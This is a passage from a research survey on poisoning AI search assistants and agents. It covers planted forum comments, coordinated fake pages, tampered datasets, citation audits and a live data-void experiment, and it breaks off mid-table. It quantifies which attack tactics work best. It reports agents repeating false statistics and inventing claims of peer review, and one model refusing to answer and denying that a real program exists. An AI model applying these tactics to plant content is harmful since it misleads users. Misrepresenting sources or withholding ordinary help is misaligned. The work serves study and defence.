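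OmniThink keeps only three passages per section of its report, so the planted text has to compete with passages from every other page. In the length test, OmniThink's mention rate given exposure moved between 25% and 50%, with no clear trend as the planted text got longer. This filter doesn't explain every missing mention, because in the full-page test OmniThink often cited the altered page without naming the product. It cited the page in 75.7% of exposed runs and named the product in 29.7%.

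When Zhang and colleagues altered every page from the most frequently retrieved Reddit community in a group, OmniThink's exposure rose to 86.4%, but its mention rate was 20.0%, slightly lower than when they altered a single page. Altering more pages doesn't always help the attacker, at least with a system that filters by relevance.

The results also varied by subject. STORM named the invented roadside-assistance company in every run exposed to it. It never named the invented cryptocurrency, although it cited the altered page in 29% of exposed runs. Even a model as small as GPT-4o-mini seems to have applied more caution to an unknown cryptocurrency than to an unknown roadside-assistance company.

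### Google's and OpenAI's research products

Zhang and colleagues couldn't run the attack on Gemini Deep Research or OpenAI Deep Research because both products fetch pages on the companies' own servers, where outside software can't alter the search results before the model reads them. The alternative was to post the false text on the live web, which they consider unethical. So they ran the 176 questions unaltered and looked at the citations.

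User-generated content made up 623 of Gemini's 5,157 citations (12.1%) and 3 of the 748 from OpenAI's product (0.4%). Gemini cited 102 user-generated pages for two or more questions in a group, and it cited one YouTube video on cancelling Xfinity for 19. OpenAI's product had no recurring user-generated citations and relied on established media, government sites and official product pages.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that Gemini may be as vulnerable as the open systems. The citation figures show only that attackers have an opportunity, since Gemini runs on a different model and nobody has measured how it responds to an altered thread. About a third of its user-generated citations were also to YouTube, where a stranger can comment under a video but can't change the video itself. The figures could also understate exposure, because products don't cite everything they retrieve. OpenAI's product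 could have been influenced by Reddit threads that it retrieved but didn't cite.

### How readily newer models recommend an invented product

In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models available in spring 2026 to see whether the agent would endorse a manipulated page by recommending the attacker's product to the user. Citing the page or mentioning the product to warn against it didn't count as endorsement.

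The experiment used 44 questions, 11 each on health, finance, law and consumer technology, with real Google results saved for each. When an agent ran its first search, the software returned the saved list with one or three of the ten results replaced by planted pages. Later searches could return the planted pages again if they were close enough to the original subject. Otherwise, they went to the live search engine and returned no planted pages. Each model faced 264 attacks, six kinds of manipulation for each question. In 572 runs without planted pages, no model recommended an invented product, so any such recommendation in the attacked runs came from the planted pages.

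The overall success rate ran from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash, with an average of 13.4%. But that average includes three kinds of manipulation that hardly ever worked: hidden commands (0.3%), hidden factual claims (2.4%) and a search snippet that promoted the product while the page itself didn't (1.2%). The other three are closer to planted content as defined earlier, and they did much better:

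| Model | One page from an apparent authority | Three apparently independent pages | An apparent authority and two pages that cite it | All six kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 11.4% | 9.1% | 31.8% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.2% | 52.3% | 50.0% | 21.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25.0% | 45.5% | 75.0% | 25.8% |
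| Gemini 3 Flash | 27.3% | 72.7% | 65.9% | 31.4% |
| Average of all 13 | 14.2% | 24.8% | 37.2% | 13.4% |

These rates apply when the planted page is already at the top of the search results, or wherever else the software put it. They correspond to the last column of the previous table, not to the overall mention rates.

Chen and colleagues varied the number of planted pages shown to Gemini 3 Flash. The attack succeeded 39% of the time with one source, 55% with two apparently independent sources and 77% with three. Three copies of the same source did no better than one, so an attacker would probably gain more by buying three different articles from a vendor than ten copies of one. In *EcoGEO* (2026), which tested three other search agents, several coordinated pages also consistently beat a single page, however that page was optimised.

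The position of the planted pages in the search results made no significant difference for Gemini 3 Flash, the only model tested this way. With three independent sources, the attack succeeded 77% of the time when the pages were at the top, 64% in the middle and 77% at the bottom. Chen and Koudas also found no effect of order for Gemini's model, but they did find one for the model behind ChatGPT, so an attacker who targets ChatGPT may still gain from a high rank.

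The most resistant models resisted in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often pointed out that the pages looked coordinated and answered from the remaining ones. GPT-5.4-mini searched only 1.36 times per question on average, which suggests that it relied more on what it had learned in training. That works for questions about password managers and index funds, but models have learned little in training about add-ons ("skills") for new agent software. Chen and colleagues then asked about these add-ons and planted three pages recommending an invented one. GPT-5.4-mini recommended it in 17 of 18 cases and the larger GPT-5.5 in 16, while Claude never recommended it.

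Claude's caution also made it unhelpful when no pages had been planted. Asked ten questions about add-ons for OpenClaw, a real agent program, it gave no useful answers, and in eight cases it denied that the program or a way of adding skills to it existed. Such answers hurt someone with a genuine new product, though they don't help an attacker who wants to promote a product.

A failed attack could still change the answer. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini score how far each answer moved towards the attacker's claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. When an authority page and two pages citing it failed to win a recommendation, 15% of answers moved by at least 0.3 compared with a clean run. Some of this movement is noise, since 2.5% of answers moved as much after hidden commands, which almost never worked.

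GPT-5.4-mini also judged whether the attacks had succeeded, although it was one of the models being tested and had written the first drafts of the planted pages. Chen and colleagues compared a sample of its judgements with Claude Opus 4.7's, and all of them matched. They also had Claude Opus 4.7 rewrite a sample of the planted pages. When they tested the rewritten pages on GPT-5.4-mini, at most one outcome changed.

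### Planting a dataset instead of a page

Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *Distributed Denial of Science*, tested agents that look for data as well as text. They copied real datasets on five socially contested subjects, altered or added figures, and wrote descriptions that argued for false findings. The real data on Philadelphia traffic stops ended in mid-2018, so they invented entries up to the end of 2024. Then they asked agents to research the subjects, using prompts that never mentioned a dataset.

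The agents tested were Anthropic's Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.7), OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.5) and Google's Gemini CLI (running Gemini 3.1 Pro). Each agent researched the five subjects with two opposite false findings, three prompts and five repetitions, for 450 runs in all. The agents retrieved the planted dataset in 84.2% of runs. They reported the false results without a caveat in 49.6% of runs, and with a caveat or some suspicion in another 9.8%. They flagged a problem in only 27 runs (6.0%), and in 23 of those they attributed it to error rather than manipulation.

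Gyevnár and colleagues describe the 49.6% as unqualified false conclusions, but their scoring rule also counts reports that repeat false statistics without drawing the false conclusion. The conclusion rate fell from 61.3% with a one-sentence request to 26.7% with a prompt that asked for a critical analysis. Part of the drop came from agents downloading the dataset less often (76.7% rather than 90.7%), and the critical prompt did not make them more likely to recognise that somebody had tampered with it.

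Gemini's agent reported the false results without a caveat in 62.0% of runs, Claude's in 55.3% and OpenAI's in 31.3%. Claude's rate is surprising because Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a clean record in the endorsement study. The models and tasks differ, but an agent that resists glowing product reviews can evidently still accept a planted dataset. Some agents made the dataset seem more credible. One falsely claimed that the study behind it had been registered in advance, and another falsely claimed that a peer-reviewed paper cited it. Others repeated the planted description's criticisms of the real dataset.

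Gyevnár and colleagues uploaded the data to private repositories on GitHub, Hugging Face, Kaggle and the Open Science Framework, where no other users could find it. They gave the agents a search tool that logged in with the researchers' credentials and changed the platforms' replies so that the private repositories looked public.

This arrangement probably raised the retrieval rate, because the agents were told to try the tool before searching the wider web, and the tool searched only the four platforms. Gyevnár and colleagues checked some runs without the instruction and found that agents still looked for datasets, but they don't report how often those agents would have found the planted one. The 84% is therefore an estimate for an agent that already searches data platforms, where a specialised subject may have few competing entries, and not for ordinary web search.

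### What a live post would still have to survive

In all of these experiments, the planted text is already in place when the agent arrives, and it stays there. A real comment has to get past a site's automatic filters and moderators, then stay up until the search engine reads the page again. The experiments did not measure how often comments would survive this process. Triedman told 404 Media that attackers have to evade moderation for as long as possible. A Reddit spokesperson told the outlet that the company has spent 20 years detecting manipulated content and inauthentic accounts, and one Reddit community for biohackers has banned a whole subject because of promotional posts.

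Moderators have a harder time catching a single planted sentence than a long advertisement. Tingwei Zhang, the study's first author, told 404 Media that a planted restaurant tip looks like any other, and moderators can hardly forbid restaurant tips. The defences that Zhang and colleagues tried on the agents' side had much the same trouble telling planted text from ordinary text. But moderators can also check an account's history and other posts, which the experiments didn't test because they had no accounts.

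The snippet test also assumes that the search engine would always show the planted sentence. Zhang and colleagues added it to whatever snippet came back, but a search engine chooses which words of a page to show, and a long thread contains thousands. They call placing the text at the end of the content conservative, which is fair for full threads but not for snippets. If the search engine showed the planted sentence in one snippet out of ten, Co-STORM's overall mention rate of 30.7% would drop to about 3%. *EcoGEO* was more realistic because it used software to extract each snippet from the planted page according to the query.

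Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the missed exposure to changes in Google's results between runs. Their software altered the page only after Google had ranked it, so the experiment could not measure how the alteration would affect the ranking. On the live web, a new comment could raise or lower a thread's ranking, and a thread that ranks well when the attacker picks it may drop before the comment is indexed.

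Luo and colleagues take the study as showing that editing one well-placed page works better than publishing many new ones. That's plausible, since the old page already ranks in search results, but Zhang and colleagues never published or simulated a new page for comparison. Other people can also delete the edit, which they can't do to a new page on the attacker's own site. An attacker who has to repost every week, from accounts that the site keeps closing, does much more work than writing 13 words.

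## Audits of cited sources: traffic, age and ease of posting

An attacker who puts a new page on their own website avoids moderators, but the page is useful only if assistants cite sites that few people visit and no editor checks. Researchers study this with audits, in which they send an assistant hundreds or thousands of questions, collect the web addresses it cites, and look up each site's traffic, credibility or publisher. Many audits also put the same questions to Google or Bing for comparison. The researchers don't plant any content, so the results describe how commercial products treat existing web pages.

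### Two ways to rank a site's traffic

Most of the traffic audits use Tranco, which merges several popularity rankings into a list of the million most popular domains (site names such as reuters.com), with rank 1 the most popular. The Cisco Umbrella list ranks domains by how often devices on networks served by Cisco look up their names. Phone apps that fetch data in the background also trigger lookups, so a high rank doesn't always mean many readers.

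Both lists miss differences between pages on the same site. A post from an hour-old Reddit account gets Reddit's rank, even if nobody has read it. Attackers could therefore still easily reach an assistant that cites only popular sites, because several of the most popular sites let anyone post. Neither list records a site's accuracy or age. A domain outside the top million has no rank, whether it gets a few hundred visitors a day or none.

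### Assistants and ordinary search compared by traffic

*Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp et al., 2025) compared Google's ordinary search with five AI systems on 4,706 queries in September 2025. Sites outside Tranco's top million made up 11% of the sites in Google's results. Among the sites the AI systems cited, the share was 14% for a version of GPT-4o that always searches, 15% for AI Overviews, 16% for Perplexity's Sonar, 17% for Gemini and 19% for GPT-4o with an optional search tool.

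GPT-4o with the optional tool had the largest share of unlisted sites, but the median rank of its listed sites was 1,124th, compared with 2,352nd for Google. The gap between these medians exaggerates the difference. The top 1,000 domains supplied 35% of GPT-4o's sites and 38% of Google's, or about 43% of the listed sites for each. Both medians fall a little beyond rank 1,000, where a small change in the mix of sites moves the median by hundreds of ranks. This version of GPT-4o also rarely searched, averaging only one link for every four queries, so its citations come from a narrower set of questions than Google's results do.

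A larger audit, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, compared six assistants with Google and Bing on 55,936 queries. These are the Tranco ranks of the sites each one returned:

| Assistant or search engine | Median rank | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 713 | 40,442 |
| Google | 746 | 41,428 |
| Perplexity | 1,362 | 48,208 |
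| Google AI Mode | 1,809 | 43,119 |
| Bing | 2,412 | 48,125 |
| Grok | 2,507 | 42,847 |
| Gemini | 3,805 | 64,121 |
| Copilot | 3,912 | 69,054 |

Zhang, Ye and colleagues conclude that every assistant except ChatGPT cites less popular sites than traditional search engines. That holds against Google, but the median sites for Perplexity and AI Mode were both more popular than Bing's. Only Gemini and Copilot were clearly behind both search engines on both measures. Google and Bing also differ from each other about as much as most of the assistants differ from Google.

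Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, found a similar split between Google's products. They collected results for 11,500 queries in December 2025 and analysed the 7,439 for which Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini all returned sources. The top 1,000 sites supplied 37.8% of sources in Google Search, 36.5% in AI Overviews and 27.9% in Gemini. The gap was wider for the first source listed, which came from a top-1,000 site for 52.7% of queries in Google Search, 40.0% in AI Overviews and 32.6% in Gemini.

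Gemini cites smaller sites more partly because some larger ones block it. Grossman and colleagues found that Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers, including the *New York Times*, the BBC and Reuters. All of them block Google-Extended, a crawler setting that lets sites refuse to let Gemini use their content. Gemini also never cited Facebook, Instagram or TikTok, which block Google-Extended too. An attacker with a small website therefore faces less competition in Gemini, but can't get into its answers through a Facebook post.

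Unlike the other audits, *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) found that AI Overviews cited the top 1,000 sites significantly more often than ordinary results did, and less popular sites less often. The researchers ran more than 11,000 real search queries on Google in 2024 and 2025, eventually covering 243 countries, and ranked the sites with the Cisco list, which covered only 77% to 79% of the sources. The ranking, countries and queries all differ from those in the other audits, so it's hard to tell which explains the disagreement. For AI Overviews, though, Grossman and colleagues found a gap of only 1.3 percentage points in the share of top-1,000 sites, which a different list might be enough to reverse.

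Together, these audits suggest that a little-visited site has a somewhat better chance of being cited by Gemini or Copilot than of appearing in Google's ordinary results. They don't support the same claim about ChatGPT or AI Overviews.

### How citations can be less popular and more credible

For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) searched Google for 55,393 trending queries between March 13 and April 21, 2026, and got 7,583 AI Overviews. They scored each cited domain from 0 to 1 with a measure that combines several expert and crowd ratings of news sites. Reuters scores 1.000, the *New York Times* 0.859 and Facebook 0.407. The sources in AI Overviews averaged 0.732, compared with 0.611 for the links on the first page of results for the same queries.

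This is consistent with the traffic findings, because popular sites aren't always credible. Suppose a results page has five links to Facebook and five to the *New York Times*. All ten links go to very popular sites, and their average credibility is 0.633. If an assistant replaces four of the Facebook links with links to small regional newspapers that score 0.8, the average rises to 0.790 and the share of very popular sites falls to 60%.

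Something similar probably happens in AI Overviews. Social and user-content platforms, including YouTube and Reddit, supplied 49.9% of first-page links but only 14.2% of the citations. Xu and colleagues say this partly explains the credibility gap.

The result also depends on how many of the ordinary links are compared. The audit counted about 32 links per results page, many more than most people read. When Xu and colleagues compared AI Overviews with only the first three links, the links were slightly more credible (0.753 against 0.736), so a user who reads only those three gets no credibility benefit from the AI answer. With the first ten links, AI Overviews were again more credible (0.730 against 0.696).

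The scores covered only 60% of the citations and 49% of the first-page links, and they leave out most sites an attacker might create. A website registered last month has no rating, so an AI Overview could cite it without lowering the average.

Two other audits found AI Overviews slightly less credible than ordinary results. Aral and colleagues used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that grades news outlets, and found that AI Overviews cited fewer high-credibility sources and more low-credibility ones. Grossman and colleagues used the same ratings for questions about what American politicians are known for. Sites with medium or low ratings made up 10.6% of the rated sources in Google Search, 11.4% in AI Overviews and 15.0% in Gemini. The choice of ratings can't fully explain why these audits disagree with Xu and colleagues, who still found AI Overviews more credible when they switched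 to Media Bias/Fact Check. The studies also differed in their queries, their dates and the number of ordinary results they compared.

Xu and colleagues also looked at the 29.8% of cited domains that didn't appear on Google's first page of results. When AI Overviews cited these domains, only 3.4% of the citations went to social and user-content platforms, compared with 18.5% when the cited site was also on the first page. For an attacker's social posts, at least, a place on the first page still seems to matter. The off-page sources were also slightly more credible on average.

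### The age of domains and pages

A domain's age is separate from a page's freshness, since a 20-year-old newspaper site can publish a page today. There is little direct evidence on whether assistants prefer old domains or new pages. The audits above can't show either preference because they don't sort citations by domain registration date or page publication date.

Traffic is a poor substitute for domain age. Old domains have usually had more time to gain visitors, but a new site can become popular within weeks, and an abandoned one can stay registered for decades without readers. To separate the effects of age and traffic, researchers need to run an experiment that places similar pages on different domains, as Guerra and colleagues did with domains of different standing.

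How quickly citations change provides some indirect evidence about page freshness. Kirsten and colleagues ran the same queries about two months apart and compared the pages returned. In AI Overviews, 18% of all the pages returned in either run appeared in both, compared with 45% in Google's ordinary results. Chance variation accounts for some of this. When Grossman and colleagues ran a smaller set of queries twice at the same time, the overlap was 66% for AI Overviews and 78% for Google Search. The much lower overlap after two months suggests that something besides chance was changing the citations.

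This turnover gives new pages more chances to be cited, but it doesn't show that they are, because one old page may replace another. Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT's search tool often adds the current year to its queries. That doesn't show that new pages are cited either, because a page can mention the year without being new.

Google seems to show AI Overviews less often when a subject is very new. Grossman and colleagues found them on 4.8% of queries that had started trending within the past five days and 12.7% of those trending for longer. They suggest that this may be a deliberate safeguard for events on which sources don't yet agree. If so, it makes breaking news harder to exploit as a data void, though the safeguard can fail. Before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, an AI Overview named Paul as the winner. Of the several sources it cited, only a Facebook post from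 a satirical sports account claimed that he had won. A single post on a site open to anyone was apparently enough to produce the error, although its author was joking and hadn't planted it for an assistant.

### Grading publishers by how easily strangers can post

Traffic and credibility are indirect guides to the question that matters most to an attacker, which is whether the attacker could publish on the cited site. Mochizuki and Noguchi (2026), in *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes*, address it more directly. They grade the publishers that assistants cite when asked about political parties in the United States and Japan:

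- *primary*: the official site of the party in the question
- *opponent*: the official site of another party
- *low barrier*: social platforms and self-run websites, where people can publish freely
- *medium barrier*: news organisations and companies, which have some editorial process
- *high barrier*: universities and governments

Two AI search models sorted the publishers by type, using web addresses and domain registration records, and people settled the cases where the models disagreed. Each publisher's type determined its grade. The grades are coarse because all news sites count as medium barrier, whether they are small local papers or national ones.

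In May 2026, Mochizuki and Noguchi collected 3,861 answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all with web search. GPT-5 almost never cited low-barrier sources (at most 0.1% of its citations in either the United States or Japan). It mostly cited the parties' own sites, which supplied 67.2% of its citations in the United States and 83.1% in Japan. Gemini cited low-barrier sources much more often (12.9% in the United States and 17.2% in Japan). Claude mostly cited medium-barrier sources in the United States (59.3%).

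A planted blog post therefore seems far more likely to be cited by Gemini than by GPT-5, at least on party politics. When Mochizuki and Noguchi gave the assistants profiles of users with different politics and levels of knowledge, the mix of publishers stayed nearly the same.

They also conclude that ruling parties are more exposed than opposition parties, because answers about them cite fewer official sites. For American questions about the ruling Republican Party, official party sites supplied only 0.9% of Claude's and Gemini's citations. But most of the other citations were to medium-barrier sources such as newspapers, which made up 78.9% of Claude's citations and 58.5% of Gemini's. Getting a false claim past a newspaper's editors is harder than posting it on Reddit, so the finding doesn't mean that an easily made post is more likely to work against a ruling party.

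Mochizuki and Noguchi attribute the differences between assistants mainly to the searches they run rather than to how the models choose among the results. The assistants' search results aren't public, so the researchers used results from the Brave search engine instead. For Claude's answers about the Republican Party, official sources made up almost the same share of Brave's results as of the citations. GPT-5's share differed from Brave's by an average of 22 to 50 percentage points, depending on the country and party group. The comparison with Brave can't show whether GPT-5 avoids low-barrier sources because it writes better queries, uses a different search engine or selects more strictly.

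### Easily posted sources are often cited but weakly reflected

An earlier round of this work, *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines* (Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues, 2025), found more low-barrier citations. In September 2025, they made up 30.9% of Gemini's citations in the United States and 19.9% in Japan. The paper's introduction gives about 30% for assistants in general, but that is the American figure for Gemini, and OpenAI's share in Japan was 7.2%. The later figures may be lower because the assistants became more selective, but the questions, some of the parties and the version of Gemini also changed, so the two rounds don't measure a trend.

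The earlier round also measured how closely the answers followed their sources. Software compared the meaning of the answer's sentences $l_j$ with that of the sentences $s_{i,m}$ on each cited page $c_i$, using lists of numbers as a retriever does. The page's score is its single closest match:

$$\max_{j,m}\ \mathrm{sim}(l_j,\ s_{i,m}).$$

A score of at least 0.9 means that some sentence in the answer nearly paraphrases one on the page. Low-barrier sources were most common among pages that scored below 0.8, while official party sites and high-barrier sources were more common among the highest-scoring pages. Mochizuki and colleagues conclude that assistants often cite easily posted pages but reflect them weakly in their answers.

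That would be bad for most attackers, who want the mention more than the link, and it fits what Huang and colleagues found for social media and forums. The same pattern appeared in another measure in the 2026 round, where low-barrier sources made up 17.2% of Gemini's Japanese citations but only 9.8% of the cited text in its answers.

The similarity score is limited evidence of how much a cited page influenced an answer. A long official page has more chances of a close match than a short post because it contains more sentences. An assistant may also rewrite a chatty post in formal prose, which could lower the score even if the claim stays the same. Even a close match doesn't show that the page influenced the answer, because the assistant could have taken the same statement from another source. An answer could also repeat a single false claim from a page that matches it weakly overall.

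The most-cited open platform varies by product. *User First Intelligence* (2026), an audit covering 11 business sectors, excluded companies' own sites and found that YouTube was the most-cited domain on AI Overviews in 8 or 9 sectors, depending on the set of questions. On ChatGPT and Copilot, YouTube wasn't among the top five in any sector. The audit had also predicted that Reddit would be among the ten most-cited domains on every product except Copilot in most sectors, but this held in only 3 of the 11. In the other eight, Reddit wasn't in ChatGPT's top ten. The general advice that "AI cites Reddit" may therefore not apply to the product or subject an attacker is targeting.

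### AI-written pages among the citations

Language models make it cheap to fill a website with articles, and assistants cite such articles. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions on politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity through their ordinary web interfaces. The assistants cited 26,266 different pages. The researchers could extract text from 19,154 of them, and Pangram, an AI-text detector, classified about 16% of those as AI-generated.

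The share was highest for Copilot (27.8%), followed by Gemini (14.7%), Perplexity (9.4%) and ChatGPT (7.3%). The 25 most-cited domains supplied only 2.9% of the AI-generated pages. The rest were spread across less-cited sites, so blocking a few large content farms would remove few of them.

Pangram probably missed some AI-written pages. It made no mistakes on 200 human-written and 200 AI-written texts, but it missed 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated content. Allaham and Diakopoulos therefore treat 16% as a lower bound, although they couldn't confirm that all 105 articles were AI-written.

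AI-written pages aren't necessarily false, and perhaps few of these were meant to influence assistants. Some were on government sites, including PubMed Central, an archive of medical research papers. The audit also didn't compare the assistants' sources with ordinary search results. If 16% of Google's results for the same questions were also AI-written, the assistants would be citing such pages no more often than Google returns them. The audit does establish that AI-written text on a little-cited site can become a source in an answer about health or politics.

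### Why a share of citations isn't a success rate

The 12.9% figure is the share of Gemini's citations that went to low-barrier pages, not the chance that a new blog post will be cited. To estimate that chance, an attacker also needs to know how many similar pages weren't cited. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 citations on a subject, and 129 of them go to different low-barrier pages. The share would be 12.9% whether 1,290 such pages exist on the subject, so that one in ten was cited, or 129,000 exist, so that one in a thousand was.

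The long list of sites that assistants cite is misleading for the same reason. In the 40 days that Xu and colleagues studied, AI Overviews cited more than 7,400 websites, 56% of them only once. So a site doesn't need to be a regular source to be cited, but nobody counted the sites that Google could have cited and didn't. Mochizuki and Noguchi state that their grades identify possible routes for an attack and don't measure how often one would succeed.

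The choice of questions may bias the estimates in the other direction. Trending searches, national parties and popular products already have plenty of pages about them, so audits of such questions can't measure the better chances that a new page may have in a data void. Measuring those chances requires researchers to publish new pages and count the failures as well as the successes, as Guerra and colleagues and Liu and colleagues did.

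## Field experiment: one invented page on a subject nobody has covered

Guerra and colleagues, at New York University Abu Dhabi, put 56 invented pages on the live web, each on a different subject with little or no coverage, and asked three commercial assistants about those subjects. The planted page appeared in 31% of the answers. Pages on an established website appeared in more than half the answers about their subjects, while pages on new sites that nobody had submitted to a search engine appeared in none.

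### Five kinds of data void

Golebiewski and boyd described three kinds of data void in 2018 and later expanded the list to five. The experiment used the longer list, with 10 to 12 subjects of each kind. Every subject had to be harmless in case a stranger came across the page. These are the five kinds, as Golebiewski and boyd define them, each with an example from the experiment:

- *Breaking news*: an event sends people searching before reliable outlets have written about it. One page attached an invented claim to a real event, the 2026 Singapore Airshow, where small aircraft were supposedly always red.
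- *Strategic new terms*: someone coins a term, fills the web with pages about it and then promotes it. The researchers coined "algorithmic sanctuary zones", places where sensors and tracking are switched off.
- *Outdated terms*: writers drop a term before searchers do. "Heart balm actions" were once lawsuits over emotional harm, and the planted page turned them into emotional-security claims for pregnant women.
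- *Fragmented concepts*: a different name for a familiar idea leads searchers to a separate set of pages. Two-factor authentication became "dual-proof login".
- *Problematic queries*: a loaded question brings up pages by people who share its premise. The example was an invented conspiracy in which governments use 5G towers to push people into rural areas.

In some of these voids, a planted page still has competition. It has none if it covers a term coined last week, but an assistant that matches "dual-proof login" to two-factor authentication can answer from many good pages.

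To check that nobody had covered a subject, the researchers asked ChatGPT-5.2 for everything it could find about it. They kept the subject if ChatGPT searched the web and reported little or nothing, although for fragmented concepts they expected it to find pages about the original idea. Before publishing, they also asked ChatGPT the planned questions about 23 of the subjects. It rejected the invented term or claim in 17 answers and related it to a real concept in the other 6. Three of those 6 answers included unsupported statements.

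When ChatGPT found nothing on a subject, it could usually tell the user so. According to Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids*, older search engines never told users that there wasn't enough information, because their designers built them to return something. The experiment tested whether a single page would change ChatGPT's answer.

### How the researchers published and tested the pages

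ChatGPT-5.2 wrote the pages, and two of the researchers checked every one. Each page was 700 to 1,000 words long, was laid out like a professional publication, and contained several markers. The airshow page, for example, cited an invented "AeroColor Safety Study 2025".

The researchers divided the pages into three groups:

- *Old domain*: 20 pages went on a site more than six years old. Other sites already linked to it, Google had indexed several of its pages, and it was connected to Search Console, Google's tool for site owners, for automatic indexing.
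- *New domain, submitted*: 21 pages went on newly created addresses at GitHub Pages, a free hosting service. These addresses had no history and no links, but the researchers submitted the pages to Google by hand.
- *New domain, not submitted*: 15 pages went on new GitHub Pages addresses and stayed there. Anyone could open them, but the researchers did nothing to bring them to a search engine's attention.

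The third group was the smallest because the researchers expected it to do badly.

They then wrote short questions that someone might ask after hearing the claim elsewhere, such as "Why are so many small aircraft painted all red?" Each question had a neutral, an excited and a sceptical version. They put the questions to ChatGPT-5.2 through its website, and to Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar Pro through APIs. Asking about 56 subjects in three tones on three assistants produced 504 answers.

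The researchers ran the questions daily and analysed the answers from day 25. By then, for each assistant, more than 80% of the pages had the same outcome as in the previous run. Over the last five days, though, only 66% to 77% of pages, depending on the assistant, kept the same outcome throughout, so a different day would have given somewhat different figures. The search engines had also had more than three weeks to find the pages, so the results don't show what an attacker could achieve in the first hours of a breaking-news void, when the least has been published on the subject.

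Any answer that cited, used or listed the page counted as a success. Of the 156 successes, 144 cited the page, 5 used it and 7 listed it. Nearly every user who received planted content could therefore have clicked through to the page it came from.

### Results by domain

The successes for each assistant and group of pages were as follows:

| Assistant | Old domain | New domain, submitted | New domain, not submitted |
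|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47 of 60 (78%) | 9 of 63 (14%) | 0 of 45 |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 23 of 60 (38%) | 27 of 63 (43%) | 0 of 45 |
| Sonar Pro | 31 of 60 (52%) | 19 of 63 (30%) | 0 of 45 |
| All three | 101 of 180 (56%) | 55 of 189 (29%) | 0 of 135 |

The bottom row gives the overall rate:

$$\frac{101+55+0}{180+189+135}=\frac{156}{504}\approx 31\%.$$

This figure depends on how the researchers divided the pages. Without the 15 that nobody submitted, the rate is 42%. An attacker would learn more from the rate for the kind of site they can publish on than from the overall rate.

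Guerra and colleagues also fitted a regression to estimate each factor's effect with the others held constant. Its results are in odds, meaning successes divided by failures. Relative to the average of the three groups, the odds of success were 17.5 times as high on the old domain, 3.4 times on new domains with submitted pages, and 0.02 times on new domains without submitted pages.

The first two ratios are so large partly because the average includes a group that never succeeded. Comparing the old domain directly with the new, submitted ones gives a much smaller ratio:

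$$\frac{17.5}{3.43}\approx 5.1.$$

The raw counts give an odds ratio of about 3.1 (101 successes to 79 failures, against 55 to 134). The regression's figure differs because it adjusts for the other factors and allows some subjects to be easier than others.

Most of the old domain's advantage came from Gemini. The success rate with Gemini fell from 78% on the old domain to 14% on the new ones, while ChatGPT used pages on the new domains slightly more often than pages on the old one. Without Gemini, the pooled rates are 45% on the old domain and 37% on the new ones, a gap of 8 points instead of 27. The regression assumes that the domain had the same effect on every assistant, so its odds ratios average over the differences between assistants.

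The pattern may arise because Gemini's answers drew on Google Search, where links and indexed pages like the old domain's help a site rank. Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT's results overlap little with Google's top results, so an established site may do little to help an attacker reach ChatGPT, although 20 pages on one site are weak evidence for that.

### Why the experiment can't isolate age

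Unlike the new domains, the old one had links from other sites, several indexed pages and automatic indexing, and it wasn't on GitHub Pages. Any of these, or its age, could have produced the difference in results, and Guerra and colleagues say separating their effects would take another study.

All 20 pages in the first group were on the same site, so anything unusual about that site affected all of them. The subjects also differed between groups, because each page appeared on only one kind of domain. The researchers asked about each page nine times, but repeating questions doesn't increase the number of pages tested, so the comparison between old and new domains is based on 20 pages in one group and 21 in the other.

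Isolating the effect of domain age would require publishing the same pages on old and new domains with similar links, hosting and indexing. An abandoned six-year-old domain with no links might do no better than a new one, and a new domain with links from several established sites might do as well as the old one.

The distinction matters because attackers can buy old domains, but links from real sites are harder to get. Guerra and colleagues say that established domains work better but cost more, and note that this fits earlier simulations. One of these, *Data Void Exploits* (Mannino, Garcia and colleagues, 2025), models a contest between people spreading disinformation and people trying to counter it, using Wikipedia's search in place of web search. More influential pages cost more in that model because the researchers assumed they would. The trade-off is plausible, but neither study measured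 what an established domain costs.

### Why the unsubmitted pages never appeared

The zero most likely means that the search engines behind the assistants never found the unsubmitted pages, which had no visitors or links. In that case, the assistants had no chance to accept or reject them. This result need not conflict with the traffic audits, in which 14% to 19% of the sites that AI systems cited were outside the million most popular, because a site can have few visitors and still be easy for a search engine to find. A local museum's website, for example, may be 15 years old, with links from the town council and a complete entry in Google's index.

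The researchers couldn't confirm this, because GitHub hosted the pages and they had no record of crawlers' visits. They also tested only 15 pages. If 18% of such pages eventually got into an answer, a sample that size would still contain no successes about one time in 20. Waiting longer than 25 days might have produced a few successes.

The unsubmitted pages had a success rate of zero and differed from a group with a 29% rate only in not having been submitted through a free form. An attacker can therefore raise the success rate from zero to 29% at almost no cost, but raising it to 56% may require an established site.

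ChatGPT used the pages submitted to Google in 43% of answers and Sonar Pro used them in 30%, but neither ever used a page that hadn't been submitted. This suggests that both assistants depend on Google's index at least indirectly, perhaps through a search supplier. Guerra and colleagues separately examined ChatGPT's search logs and couldn't determine whether it uses its own search system, someone else's, or a mixture of the two.

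### Some subjects were much easier than others

Adding up the results for individual pages gives these success rates by kind of void:

| Kind of void | Answers with the planted page |
|---|---|
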